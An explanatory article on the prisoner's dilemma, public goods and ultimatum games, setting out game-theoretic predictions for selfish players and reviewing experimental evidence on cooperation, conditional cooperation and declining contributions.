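# Human cooperation and fairness in experimental games, as evidence against Nash-equilibrium play and as a model for artificial agents

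## What does equilibrium analysis predict in the three games?

In experimental games, volunteers make decisions, usually for real money, that affect one another's earnings. Much of the research on human cooperation and fairness uses three of these games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to help the other at some cost to themselves (cooperate) or not (defect). In the public goods game, the members of a group decide how much to pay into a common fund. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, predicts that players who care only about their own earnings will defect in the first game, contribute nothing in the second and offer next to nothing in the third. People in experiments often do otherwise. Economists have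 drawn conclusions about human motives from this gap between prediction and behavior, and designers of artificial agents have taken the human results as a model. How strongly the gap supports those conclusions depends on what the theory predicts and on which assumptions.

### Payoffs, utility and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan for what the player will do in every situation that could arise, including situations that never do.

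The word "payoff" can mean two things. A player's material payoff is the money or points the player earns. Utility is a number for how much the player values an outcome, and people may value things other than their own money. In its simplest form, utility records only an order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example in which the numbers 3, 2 and 1, assigned to three goods, describe exactly the same preferences as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. An experimenter can fix the material payoffs of a game but not the players' utilities, yet the standard predictions treat the two as the same.

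The theory's central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. The outcome may still be bad for every player. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the concept as an "equilibrium point" and proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that players may randomise.

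### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game in 1950 because they doubted that people would settle on equilibria. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Staying silent is called "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". The game depends only on how each player ranks the four results, not on the exact prison terms. From best to worst, the results are: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Common payoffs for these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Player A's payoff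 comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation for A, and the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, because in every other outcome a cooperator can gain by switching to defection. The gain is 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other player defects.

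A can follow this argument without guessing what B is thinking or even knowing B's payoffs. Talking does not help, because an unenforceable promise leaves the payoffs unchanged, and A still does best by breaking a promise to cooperate even if B will keep one. Taking turns does not help either. If B moves second and has seen A cooperate, B still prefers 5 to 3, so A, foreseeing this, defects. David Hume described this sequential case in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who both lose their harvests because neither helps the other.

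### Repeated play

If the same two people play repeatedly and both know the number of rounds, the prediction does not change, even though each can reward or punish what the other did before. Suppose there are ten rounds. No round follows the tenth, so it is a one-shot game and both players defect, whatever has happened up to then. In round nine, both know that nothing they do can affect round ten, so they defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. The players earn 10 each over the ten rounds, when they could have earned 30 each by cooperating throughout.

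Backward induction assumes much more about the players than dominance does. Each must expect the other to reason backward from the last round, and must expect the other to expect the same of them. Each must also keep believing this after a run of mutual cooperation that the theory rules out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that rational players may cooperate until close to the end if they think there is even a small chance that the other is following a simple rule of returning cooperation for cooperation.

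An uncertain end removes the last round, and with it the place where the induction starts. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability *p*. Two strategies for this setting recur throughout the literature:

- **Grim trigger** cooperates until either player has defected, and then defects for ever.
- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move.

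Let both players use grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) in all. Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*,

that is, when *p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At exactly 0.5 both courses are worth 6. At 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. So two entirely selfish players can cooperate indefinitely, each of them held to it by the prospect of losing the other's cooperation.

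The threshold is higher with tit-for-tat. A player facing this strategy can defect, cooperate in the next round while being punished, and repeat the cycle, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That sequence is worth 5/(1 − *p*²), which exceeds the 3/(1 − *p*) from steady cooperation unless *p* is at least two-thirds. Above that level, two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium, but retaliating is not always in their interest. If one defects by accident, tit-for-tat requires the other to retaliate, which starts the same alternation of 5 and 0. The other player would do better to overlook the defection and return to 3 per round. At *p* = 0.9, overlooking it is worth 30 and retaliating about 26.

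The economist Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes such plans. It requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points they never reach if they follow those plans. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect when *p* is at least 0.5, because once both players are defecting for good, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. Tit-for-tat is generally not subgame-perfect. It is famous for winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, though it came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication some twenty-five years later.

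Mutual cooperation is only one of many equilibria when the end is uncertain. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that if players give enough weight to the future, any feasible average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on that player. In the example that minimum is 1, which anyone can secure by always defecting. An average of 3 each therefore qualifies, and so does an average of 4 for one player and 1.5 for the other. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Because selfish players may cooperate in a game with no known end, the informative experiments are those in which the game is played once or the players know which round is the last.

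### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups and lets people cooperate by degrees. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Every player privately decides how many to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. For each token in the fund, every member of the group receives 0.4 tokens, whether or not that member contributed. Economists call this figure the marginal per-capita return. A player's earnings are

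20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

If all four players contribute everything, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider earns 20 + 24 = 44 and the other three earn 24 each. The table gives one player's earnings from contributing everything or nothing when some of the others contribute everything.

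| Others who contribute 20 | Player contributes 20 | Player contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Keeping the tokens is worth 12 more in every row. Each token a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Since this holds for every token, contributing nothing is a selfish player's dominant strategy, and universal free riding is the only Nash equilibrium. The game remains a social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate, as long as the return per token is below 1 and above one divided by the number of players, here 0.25. The numbers vary between experiments. In the version in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, the fund doubles before the players share it, which gives a return of 0.5 with four players.

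The gain from free riding is always 12, so a selfish player in a one-shot game has no reason to care what the others give. Selfish players would still free ride if the game were repeated up to a known last round, by the same backward induction as before. Over ten rounds, each would earn 200 tokens, compared with 320 if everyone contributed in every round.

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

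In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder some part of 100 units of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. They play once and anonymously.

In the ultimatum game, unlike the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Nash equilibrium by itself predicts almost nothing. Suppose the proposer offers 40 and the responder plans to accept 40 or more and refuse anything less. The proposer cannot gain by changing the offer, because a lower one would be rejected and a higher one would give money away. The responder cannot gain by changing the plan, because accepting 40 beats getting nothing and no lower offer is made. So 40 is an equilibrium offer, and the same reasoning works for 10, 90 or any other division of the 100. In another equilibrium there is no deal at all, because the responder would refuse every offer and the proposer,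 who cannot gain by offering more, offers zero.

Subgame perfection narrows the set of equilibria by requiring the responder's plan to be optimal after every possible offer, including those the proposer does not make. A responder who cares only about money would take an offer of 10 over nothing, so a threat to refuse it is not credible. The same is true of any positive offer, while at zero the responder is indifferent. If offers must be in whole units, this leaves two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one, the proposer offers 1 and the responder would have refused 0; in the other, the proposer offers 0 and the responder accepts it. The proposer gets all or almost all of the money in both.

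The prediction about the responder is more secure than the one about the proposer, because only the proposer's choice depends on beliefs about what the other player will do. A proposer who cares only about money might think that an offer of 10 has a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, while an offer of 40 is certain to be accepted. The low offer would then earn the proposer 27 on average and the high one 60, so the proposer would offer 40 simply to make more money. A high offer therefore doesn't prove that the proposer is generous.

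In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides the 100 and the recipient has no say. It is hardly a game in the technical sense, because the dictator has no response to anticipate. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all 100. If a dictator does give something, fear of rejection cannot explain it.

### The assumption of self-interest

Each of these is a selfish prediction, which combines equilibrium analysis with the assumption that each player values only their own material payoff. When the prediction depends on what a player expects others to choose, as in backward induction and the proposer's decision, it also assumes that the players know this is all the others value.

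Game theory does not assume that players care only about their own money. A utility function may cover anything a player cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory illustrates this with two saints who want nothing for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other those of Bogotá, and an aid agency's rules for its donations can still put them in a prisoner's dilemma. A game that is a prisoner's dilemma in money may also not be one in utility. Suppose both players value the other's points exactly as much as their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to each of them, an outcome where only one cooperates is worth 5, and mutual defection is worth 2. Cooperating gives a player 6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other defects. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy, and mutual cooperation is the only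 Nash equilibrium.

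## How often do people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma?

Flood and Dresher ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment at RAND in January 1950. Researchers have since run many variations of it, and players often cooperate at least some of the time, as Holt and Roth (2004) note in *The Nash equilibrium*. How many people cooperate depends heavily on whether players will meet again and whether they know when the game ends.

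### The RAND experiment

One pair of players played the game below a hundred times, communicating only through their choices. The payoffs are in cents, with Row's first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Mutual cooperation paid Column twice as much as Row, but defection was still dominant for both. Backward induction therefore predicts a hundred rounds of mutual defection, which would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents. Cooperating in every round would have earned Row 50 cents and Column a dollar. They earned 40 cents and 65 cents, as Roth reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993). Row cooperated in 68 rounds and Column in 78, according to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60. Row resented the smaller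 payoff and defected at intervals. Column wrote "The stinker" in a log of comments and retaliated in the next round. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, then Row defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not, in general, play equilibrium strategies, and that a rule of splitting the difference described the results better. Nash disagreed. He wrote to them that a hundred rounds with the same partner are one long game, not a hundred trials of a short one. Constant defection is still the only exact equilibrium of the long game, but two players who both use grim trigger come very close to one. Row's best response to grim trigger is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns half a cent more than the 50 cents from cooperating throughout. Nash thought a hundred rounds far too many for anyone to reason backward through,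 so he expected people to play roughly as if the end were uncertain, with some aggression in the last few rounds. He was surprised by how much money the pair had wasted, and wrote that "One would have thought them more rational."

Nash also proposed a better test, in which players would change partners every round and not learn the others' choices until the end. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation. Nash had the stronger case, since one pair's play in a long game is very weak evidence of what either player would have done in a short one. He later co-wrote a 1954 report on other experimental games that, as Roth notes, advised against keeping the same players together. Changing partners is now a standard way of studying one-shot play.

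### Games played once

If players are selfish, nobody should cooperate in a one-shot game. People most often contrast this prediction with the results of David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which cooperation averaged 47.4 per cent and ranged from 5 to 96.9 per cent. The average is a poor estimate of one-shot cooperation because Sally pooled very different designs, including repeated games and games in which the players could talk first. Talking raised cooperation substantially, although unenforceable promises should make no difference to selfish players. For one-shot dilemmas alone, *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual range at 40 to 60 per cent.

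Some of the variation might come from the payoffs. Write *T* for the payoff from defecting alone (the temptation), *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating alone, so that *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. In the example of the previous section these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The economist Friederike Mengel describes a game by three proportions:

- **Temptation**, (*T* − *R*)/*T*, measures what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. In the example it is 0.4.
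- **Risk**, (*P* − *S*)/*P*, measures what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Here it is 1.
- **Efficiency**, (*R* − *P*)/*R*, measures what both gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Here it is 0.67.

A selfish player defects whatever the game's risk, temptation and efficiency, so none of them should affect cooperation. Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-study of 96 studies, found that they do. In the 73 games that people played once or with changing partners, people cooperated less where risk was higher, while temptation explained nothing further once Mengel controlled for risk and efficiency. On this evidence, people who defect in one-shot games do so more from fear of being exploited than from greed.

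Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, re-examined those 73 games and found that some were not prisoner's dilemmas in the strict sense. In a few, defection was not strictly dominant. In 30 others, the players' combined earnings were at least as high when one exploited the other as when both cooperated, so mutual cooperation was not clearly the best result for the pair. Among the 36 games without either problem, the estimated effect of risk shrank from −0.26 to −0.05 and was no longer statistically significant. Because this sample was small and its experiments differed in much besides their payoffs, Gächter and colleagues ran their own experiments with a total of 1,993 participants.

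After a preliminary experiment with 62 people, they built eight games, one for each combination of low and high values of the proportions. *R* was 500 in all of them. In one study, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played all eight games and learned the results only at the end. In another, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers each played one game. The instructions called the two options A and B. The last three columns show the percentage who cooperated.

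| *T* | *P* | *S* | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

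Risk had no significant effect in any of the groups. Temptation had a large effect, but only among people who played all eight games. They could see the payoffs change from one game to the next while everything else stayed the same, which may have prompted them to respond. People who played a single game could not make this comparison, and only efficiency mattered for them. About 59 per cent cooperated in the four games with a low payoff for mutual defection, compared with about 52 per cent in the four with a high one. These results give little support to the idea that fear of exploitation is the main reason people defect, though it may matter more in the kind of game that Gächter and colleagues left out.

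An effect of seven percentage points is modest, but it is hard to reconcile with pure selfishness, because a selfish player defects in all eight games. About two-thirds of the students cooperated in some games and defected in others, while 25 per cent always defected and 8 per cent always cooperated, so cooperation was not confined to a fixed group of unselfish people. Students who thought their partner likely to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves, whereas a selfish player would defect regardless of what they expected. This pattern fits conditional cooperation, which researchers have studied mostly in public goods games, but it may also arise because people who have decided to cooperate assume that others will do the same.

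### Games with a known last round

When the number of rounds is known, the prediction for selfish players is still zero cooperation, but people have to reason backward from the last round to see this, and they may need to learn it from experience. Experimenters therefore have people play the whole repeated game many times, with new partners each time. Early results conflicted. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that defection set in earlier as people gained experience, as it should if they are learning backward induction, but James Andreoni and John Miller reported in 1993 that it set in later.

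Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain the conflict by two kinds of learning with opposite effects. They re-analyzed the raw data of five earlier experiments, with 340 participants, and ran a new one. Beginners tend to switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate as long as their partner does, up to some chosen round, and defect from then on. The first defection then comes later, because the haphazard early defections disappear. But once people are using thresholds, they gradually choose earlier rounds, and the first defection comes earlier. Which effect shows up in an experiment depends on the payoffs, the number of rounds and how long the experiment runs. In the five older experiments, average cooperation rose with experience in games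 of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight.

People also cooperate more at the start of longer games. Many researchers have attributed this to the difficulty of reasoning back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues instead attribute it to the larger potential gain from cooperating in a longer game. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player either uses grim trigger or always defects. Over ten rounds, against a partner who uses grim trigger, a player earns 30 with grim trigger and 14 by defecting. Against a partner who always defects, the player earns 9 with grim trigger and 10 by defecting. Grim trigger therefore gains 16 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so it is the better choice for a player who thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is above 1 in 17. Over four rounds, that threshold rises to 1 in 5. Over two rounds, starting with grim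 trigger gains the player nothing, even if the partner is certain to cooperate.

The basin of attraction of constant defection is the range of beliefs for which it is the better choice. In the new experiment, two versions of the game differed in length, but their payoffs made this range the same size, and first-round cooperation was similar in both. If cooperation had depended on the number of steps of reasoning, people should have cooperated more in the longer game.

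As people gain experience with repeated games of a fixed length, they start defecting in earlier rounds, but this shift is so slow that no laboratory session lasts long enough to show where it ends. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each of their participants learned and used the estimates to simulate further play. Cooperation kept declining in the simulations, but an appreciable amount could survive even after long experience if the game's payoffs and length had favored cooperation from the start.

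Mao and colleagues had 94 Mechanical Turk workers play up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. Players had a new anonymous partner for every game, and the payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1. On the first day, more than 80 per cent cooperated in the opening round. The first defection came progressively earlier for about a week, then stopped shifting. Of the 94 players, 58 had shifted to defecting from a point between rounds seven and ten. In at least 80 per cent of their games, the other 36 cooperated through the last round as long as their partner did.

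Mao and colleagues call these 36 players resilient cooperators. They probably did not cooperate by mistake. Defecting in the tenth round gains a player two points whatever the partner does, and they had hundreds of chances to notice this. From the second day on, they earned less than the other players. After the experiment, 38 of the 94 players said they had deliberately avoided being the first to defect, even after seeing others act selfishly.

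The resilient cooperators also reduced what selfish players could gain by defecting earlier. With these payoffs, a player who starts defecting one round earlier gains two points against a partner who was about to defect anyway, but loses two against a partner who would have cooperated for longer. In a learning model that Mao and colleagues simulated, a large enough minority of resilient cooperators permanently stopped the decline in cooperation.

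The experiment is imperfect evidence of how strangers behave, because each player met the same partners several times over the month, though without recognizing them. Mao and colleagues had divided the players into two daily sessions of fewer than 60 people. A player who undermined cooperation in the group could therefore expect to suffer for it later, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised cooperation. It cannot explain the difference between the 36 players and the other 58, because both groups faced the same prospect.

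### Games with an uncertain end

Experimenters make the end of a repeated game uncertain by having a computer or a die decide after each round whether play continues. This uncertainty can allow even selfish players to cooperate in equilibrium. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed these experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018) and found that people cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue, and more in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium than in games where it can't. The latter difference grows with experience, and people learn to defect in games without a cooperative equilibrium.

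The existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not guarantee that people will reach it. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation could stay low in games that had one, and that it became common only where cooperating was also a reasonable bet against an unknown partner. The calculation is the same as for a known number of rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability *p*, grim trigger is better than constant defection if the chance that the partner also uses grim trigger exceeds

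(1 − *p*)/(3*p* − 1).

At *p* = 0.5, where grim trigger first becomes an equilibrium, this equals 1, so a player would have to be certain that the partner is playing grim trigger. The required chance falls to 1 in 2 at 0.6, 1 in 5 at 0.75, and 1 in 17 at 0.9. The last two figures are the same as for games of exactly four and ten rounds, which are the expected lengths at those continuation probabilities. The two kinds of game may therefore be equally favorable to cooperation at first, but only the one with a known end gives experienced players a reason to defect earlier and earlier.

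People in these games behave broadly as the theory of selfish players predicts, so high cooperation in them is not evidence of unselfishness.

### A choice put to people in 125 countries

Most participants in cooperation experiments have been students, and most have lived in Western countries. To get a wider view, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk added a one-shot game to the Gallup World Poll. They published the results in *Science* as *Homo cooperans* (2026), with 101,123 participants in 125 countries. The samples represent 92 per cent of the world's adults. The researchers matched each participant with an unknown person from the same country, and each of the two chose between $100 and $70 for themselves. If both chose $70, a charity that fights global warming would receive $400. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, a companion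 paper, set out the payoffs like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | $70, $70 (and $400 to charity) | $70, $100 |
| **Player defects** | $100, $70 | $100, $100 |

Defecting earns a player $30 more whatever the other person does, so it is strictly dominant in material payoffs. But this game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because each player earns $30 less when both cooperate than when both defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would earn more by cooperating. Cooperation here produces an overall gain only if the good done by the donation is counted, and most of that good goes to other people.

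The game doesn't become a prisoner's dilemma for players who care about the climate either. Suppose a player values the $400 donation as much as receiving *v* dollars. If *v* is below $30, defecting is still better whatever the other person does, and two such players lose nothing by both defecting rather than both cooperating. If *v* is above $30, a player does better by matching the other person's choice. Two such players are in a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A player who thinks the other person has a 47 per cent chance of cooperating should cooperate if *v* is above about $64, or 16 cents for each dollar donated.

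The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of people cooperated worldwide. The companion paper gives the same figure for a random half of the sample (50,339 people). National rates ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to 91 or 92 per cent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and were above half in 121 of the 125 countries. People who were more educated, altruistic, patient or willing to take risks cooperated more often. Men and women did not differ on average, and age made no difference.

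In the 114 countries where the choice could have real consequences, cooperating by choosing $70 had an expected cost of less than three cents. The researchers paid out in only one of these countries, drawn at random, and to only one in ten participants there, so any one choice had about a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting. In the other 11 countries the question was hypothetical. A low chance of payment doesn't necessarily change what people choose, but it reduces the money they expect to lose by giving the answer that sounds better to an interviewer.

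In a 2021 study, Angelo Romano and colleagues ran a conventional prisoner's dilemma online with about 18,000 people in 42 countries, all of which were also in Andre and colleagues' new study. Countries that cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in the other, but Andre's measure accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in Romano's. It had no correlation with national estimates that Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues had drawn from more than 1,500 earlier studies. Andre and colleagues suspect that this is because those studies differed in design. Even so, the 69 per cent is better evidence of how many people would give up some money for a shared cause than of how many would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

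The researchers also asked participants how many out of 100 people in their country would choose the $70. The average guess was 47, far below the actual 69, and people were too pessimistic in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany 86 per cent cooperated and the average guess was 47.6. People who expected more cooperation were more likely to cooperate, and this link was strong in Finland and much weaker in Egypt. In a prisoner's dilemma it would suggest conditional cooperation. In this game it also has a simpler explanation, because giving up $30 achieves nothing unless the other person does the same. The researchers also told a randomly chosen group that most of the world's population regards climate change as a serious problem, which raised both expected and actual cooperation. The news may have made people more hopeful about their partner, but it may also have persuaded some of them that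 the donation was worth more.

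## How much do people contribute to a public good, and why do contributions fall?

People in public goods games usually contribute 40 to 60 per cent of the tokens they start with (*New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, 2025). A selfish player would contribute nothing. Over repeated rounds contributions usually fall, but seldom to zero. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, cite a comparison of 237 games in which contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round.

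Economists have two main explanations for the decline. One is that most people are willing to contribute if others do, and cut back when others give less than they had hoped. The other is that many people don't realize at first that contributing loses them money, and they give less as they learn this. Contributions would start high and fall under either explanation, so the pattern alone is not enough to choose between them.

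### What raises and lowers contributions

In 1984 Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas published an experiment that varied the size of the group and the marginal per-capita return, which was 0.4 in the earlier example. Students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in fixed groups. The table shows the average percentage of their endowment they contributed.

| | Return of 0.3 | Return of 0.75 |
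|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4** | 19 | 57 |
| **Groups of 10** | 33 | 59 |

The return on contributions made a large difference to how much people gave, although a selfish player would free ride at either level. At the lower return, contributions fell from 43 per cent in the first round to 17 per cent in the tenth. At the higher return, they fell only from 60 to 57 per cent.

Both accounts can explain this. In a group of four, a contributed token costs the giver 0.7 at the lower return and brings the other three members 0.9 between them. At the higher return it costs 0.25 and brings them 2.25, so a generous person has more reason to give. But people who contribute by mistake also lose less at the higher return, so they are less likely to notice the mistake.

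The effect of group size is harder to interpret. At a return of 0.3, groups of ten gave more than groups of four, perhaps because each token brings the others a total of 2.7 instead of 0.9. At a return of 0.75, the others' gain also triples, but contributions hardly changed with group size. Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams later tried groups of 40 and 100, rewarding the students with course credit. In these groups, contributions did not differ significantly between returns of 0.3 and 0.75, and they did not decline with repetition.

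*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003), a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups, confirmed that a higher return raises contributions. People also contributed more when they could communicate, when they stayed in the same group throughout, and when the instructions described contributing in positive terms. They contributed less if they had taken part in such experiments before, if their endowments were unequal, or if the experimenter first asked them to guess what others would do.

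### Measuring conditional cooperation

A person who contributes little may be selfish, or may expect little from the others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, used a version of the strategy method to separate these two explanations. Each member of a group of four chooses an ordinary contribution and also fills in a table, stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A random draw then picks one member, whose contribution is the table entry for the average of the other three's ordinary contributions. Any of the 21 entries could therefore cost the player money, and the player doesn't have to guess what the others will do when filling in the table.

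A free rider enters zero in all 21 rows, and a conditional cooperator enters larger amounts as the others' average rises. Of the 44 people in this experiment, about a third were free riders and half were conditional cooperators. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that standard theories of altruism predict a person will contribute the same amount however much the others give, so simple altruism doesn't explain the conditional cooperators.

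The proportions vary from sample to sample, but conditional cooperators are usually the largest group. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, compared 20 samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies with five from elsewhere. On average, conditional cooperators made up 59 per cent of the WEIRD samples and 51 per cent of the others, while free riders made up 12 and 21 per cent. In their own one-shot experiments, people in the United States and Britain contributed more than people in Morocco and Turkey. The tables people filled in were similar in all four countries. The difference in contributions came mostly from what people expected of others, and expectations were higher in the United States and Britain.

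The term "conditional cooperator" overstates how cooperative some of these people are, because it covers anyone whose contributions rise with those of others, however slowly. *New Categories* reports an unpaid online questionnaire in Hungary, in which 80 per cent of the 265 respondents were conditional cooperators by the usual rule. Only 43 per cent of the sample matched the others' contributions exactly. Another 14 per cent gave more when others did but never more than the others' average, and the paper proposes calling them conditional free riders. Exact matching may be more common when no money is at stake, since only 10 per cent of the participants in a much larger paid experiment in Switzerland did it.

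### How imperfect matching makes contributions fall

If everyone contributes 10 tokens in the first round and 80 per cent of the previous round's average in each later round, contributions fall to 8, 6.4 and then 5.1 tokens. By the tenth round they are about 1.3 tokens (10 × 0.8⁹), although nobody in the group is a free rider.

A free rider can produce the same decline even when everyone else matches perfectly. Suppose three players in a group of four each contribute the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round, while the fourth always contributes nothing. If the three start at 10, each gives 6.7 in round two, the average of 10, 10 and 0. They each give 4.4 in round three and about 0.3 by round ten.

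Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, asked which process causes the decline in real groups. Their 140 students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. All filled in the strategy-method table, and from their answers 55 per cent were classed as conditional cooperators and 23 per cent as free riders. Another 12 per cent contributed more as others contributed more, up to a point, and then less, and 10 per cent fitted no type. The students also played ten ordinary rounds, with new groups each time, and guessed in every round what the other three would contribute. Half filled in the table before playing the rounds, and the rest did so afterwards.

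Average contributions started at 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens per round. Students' beliefs about what others would contribute fell slightly faster, by about 0.75 tokens per round, but contributions were almost always below those beliefs. Each new belief was close to a weighted average of the student's previous belief (weight 0.57) and what the others had just contributed (0.42). Because the weights add up to nearly 1, this way of forming beliefs does not itself make students more pessimistic. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who updated their beliefs this way and contributed exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed level.

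Contributions fell once the simulated players used the real tables. On average these came to

contribution = 0.96 + 0.43 × others' average.

If everyone followed this rule and expected the others to repeat their last contributions, an average of 8 tokens would drop to 4.4 in the second round and 2.8 in the third. Actual contributions fell more slowly because people revised their beliefs only partly, and because they gave more than their tables implied, especially early on. A simulation that included both features reproduced the observed averages almost exactly.

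Replacing all the players with identical average ones made little difference until the last few rounds, and Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that the decline doesn't depend on free riders. The free riders' zeros do lower the average rule, but the average slope for the other 77 per cent of players is only about 0.55, so contributions would still fall from 8 tokens without them.

The simulation shows that people with these tables will produce such a decline, but not why they fill in the tables as they do. Someone who wrongly believed that matching the others' contributions earned them the most would enter the same numbers and produce the same decline.

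### Early tests for confusion

The standard public goods game makes it hard to tell kindness from error. A selfish player does best by contributing nothing, and contributions cannot be negative, so any mistake that player makes looks like cooperation.

James Andreoni tested the learning explanation in a 1988 experiment, which he describes in his lecture notes, *Experiments on Linear Public Goods Games*. Some students, the "partners", played ten rounds in a fixed group of five, and others, the "strangers", changed groups every round. Partners' contributions fell from 48 per cent of their endowment in the first round to 12 per cent in the tenth, and strangers' contributions fell from 51 to 24 per cent. Andreoni then announced that they would play again, and partners' contributions immediately returned to their first-round level. If contributions had fallen because people had learned that free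 riding pays, they should have stayed low, since people would not forget this in a few minutes.

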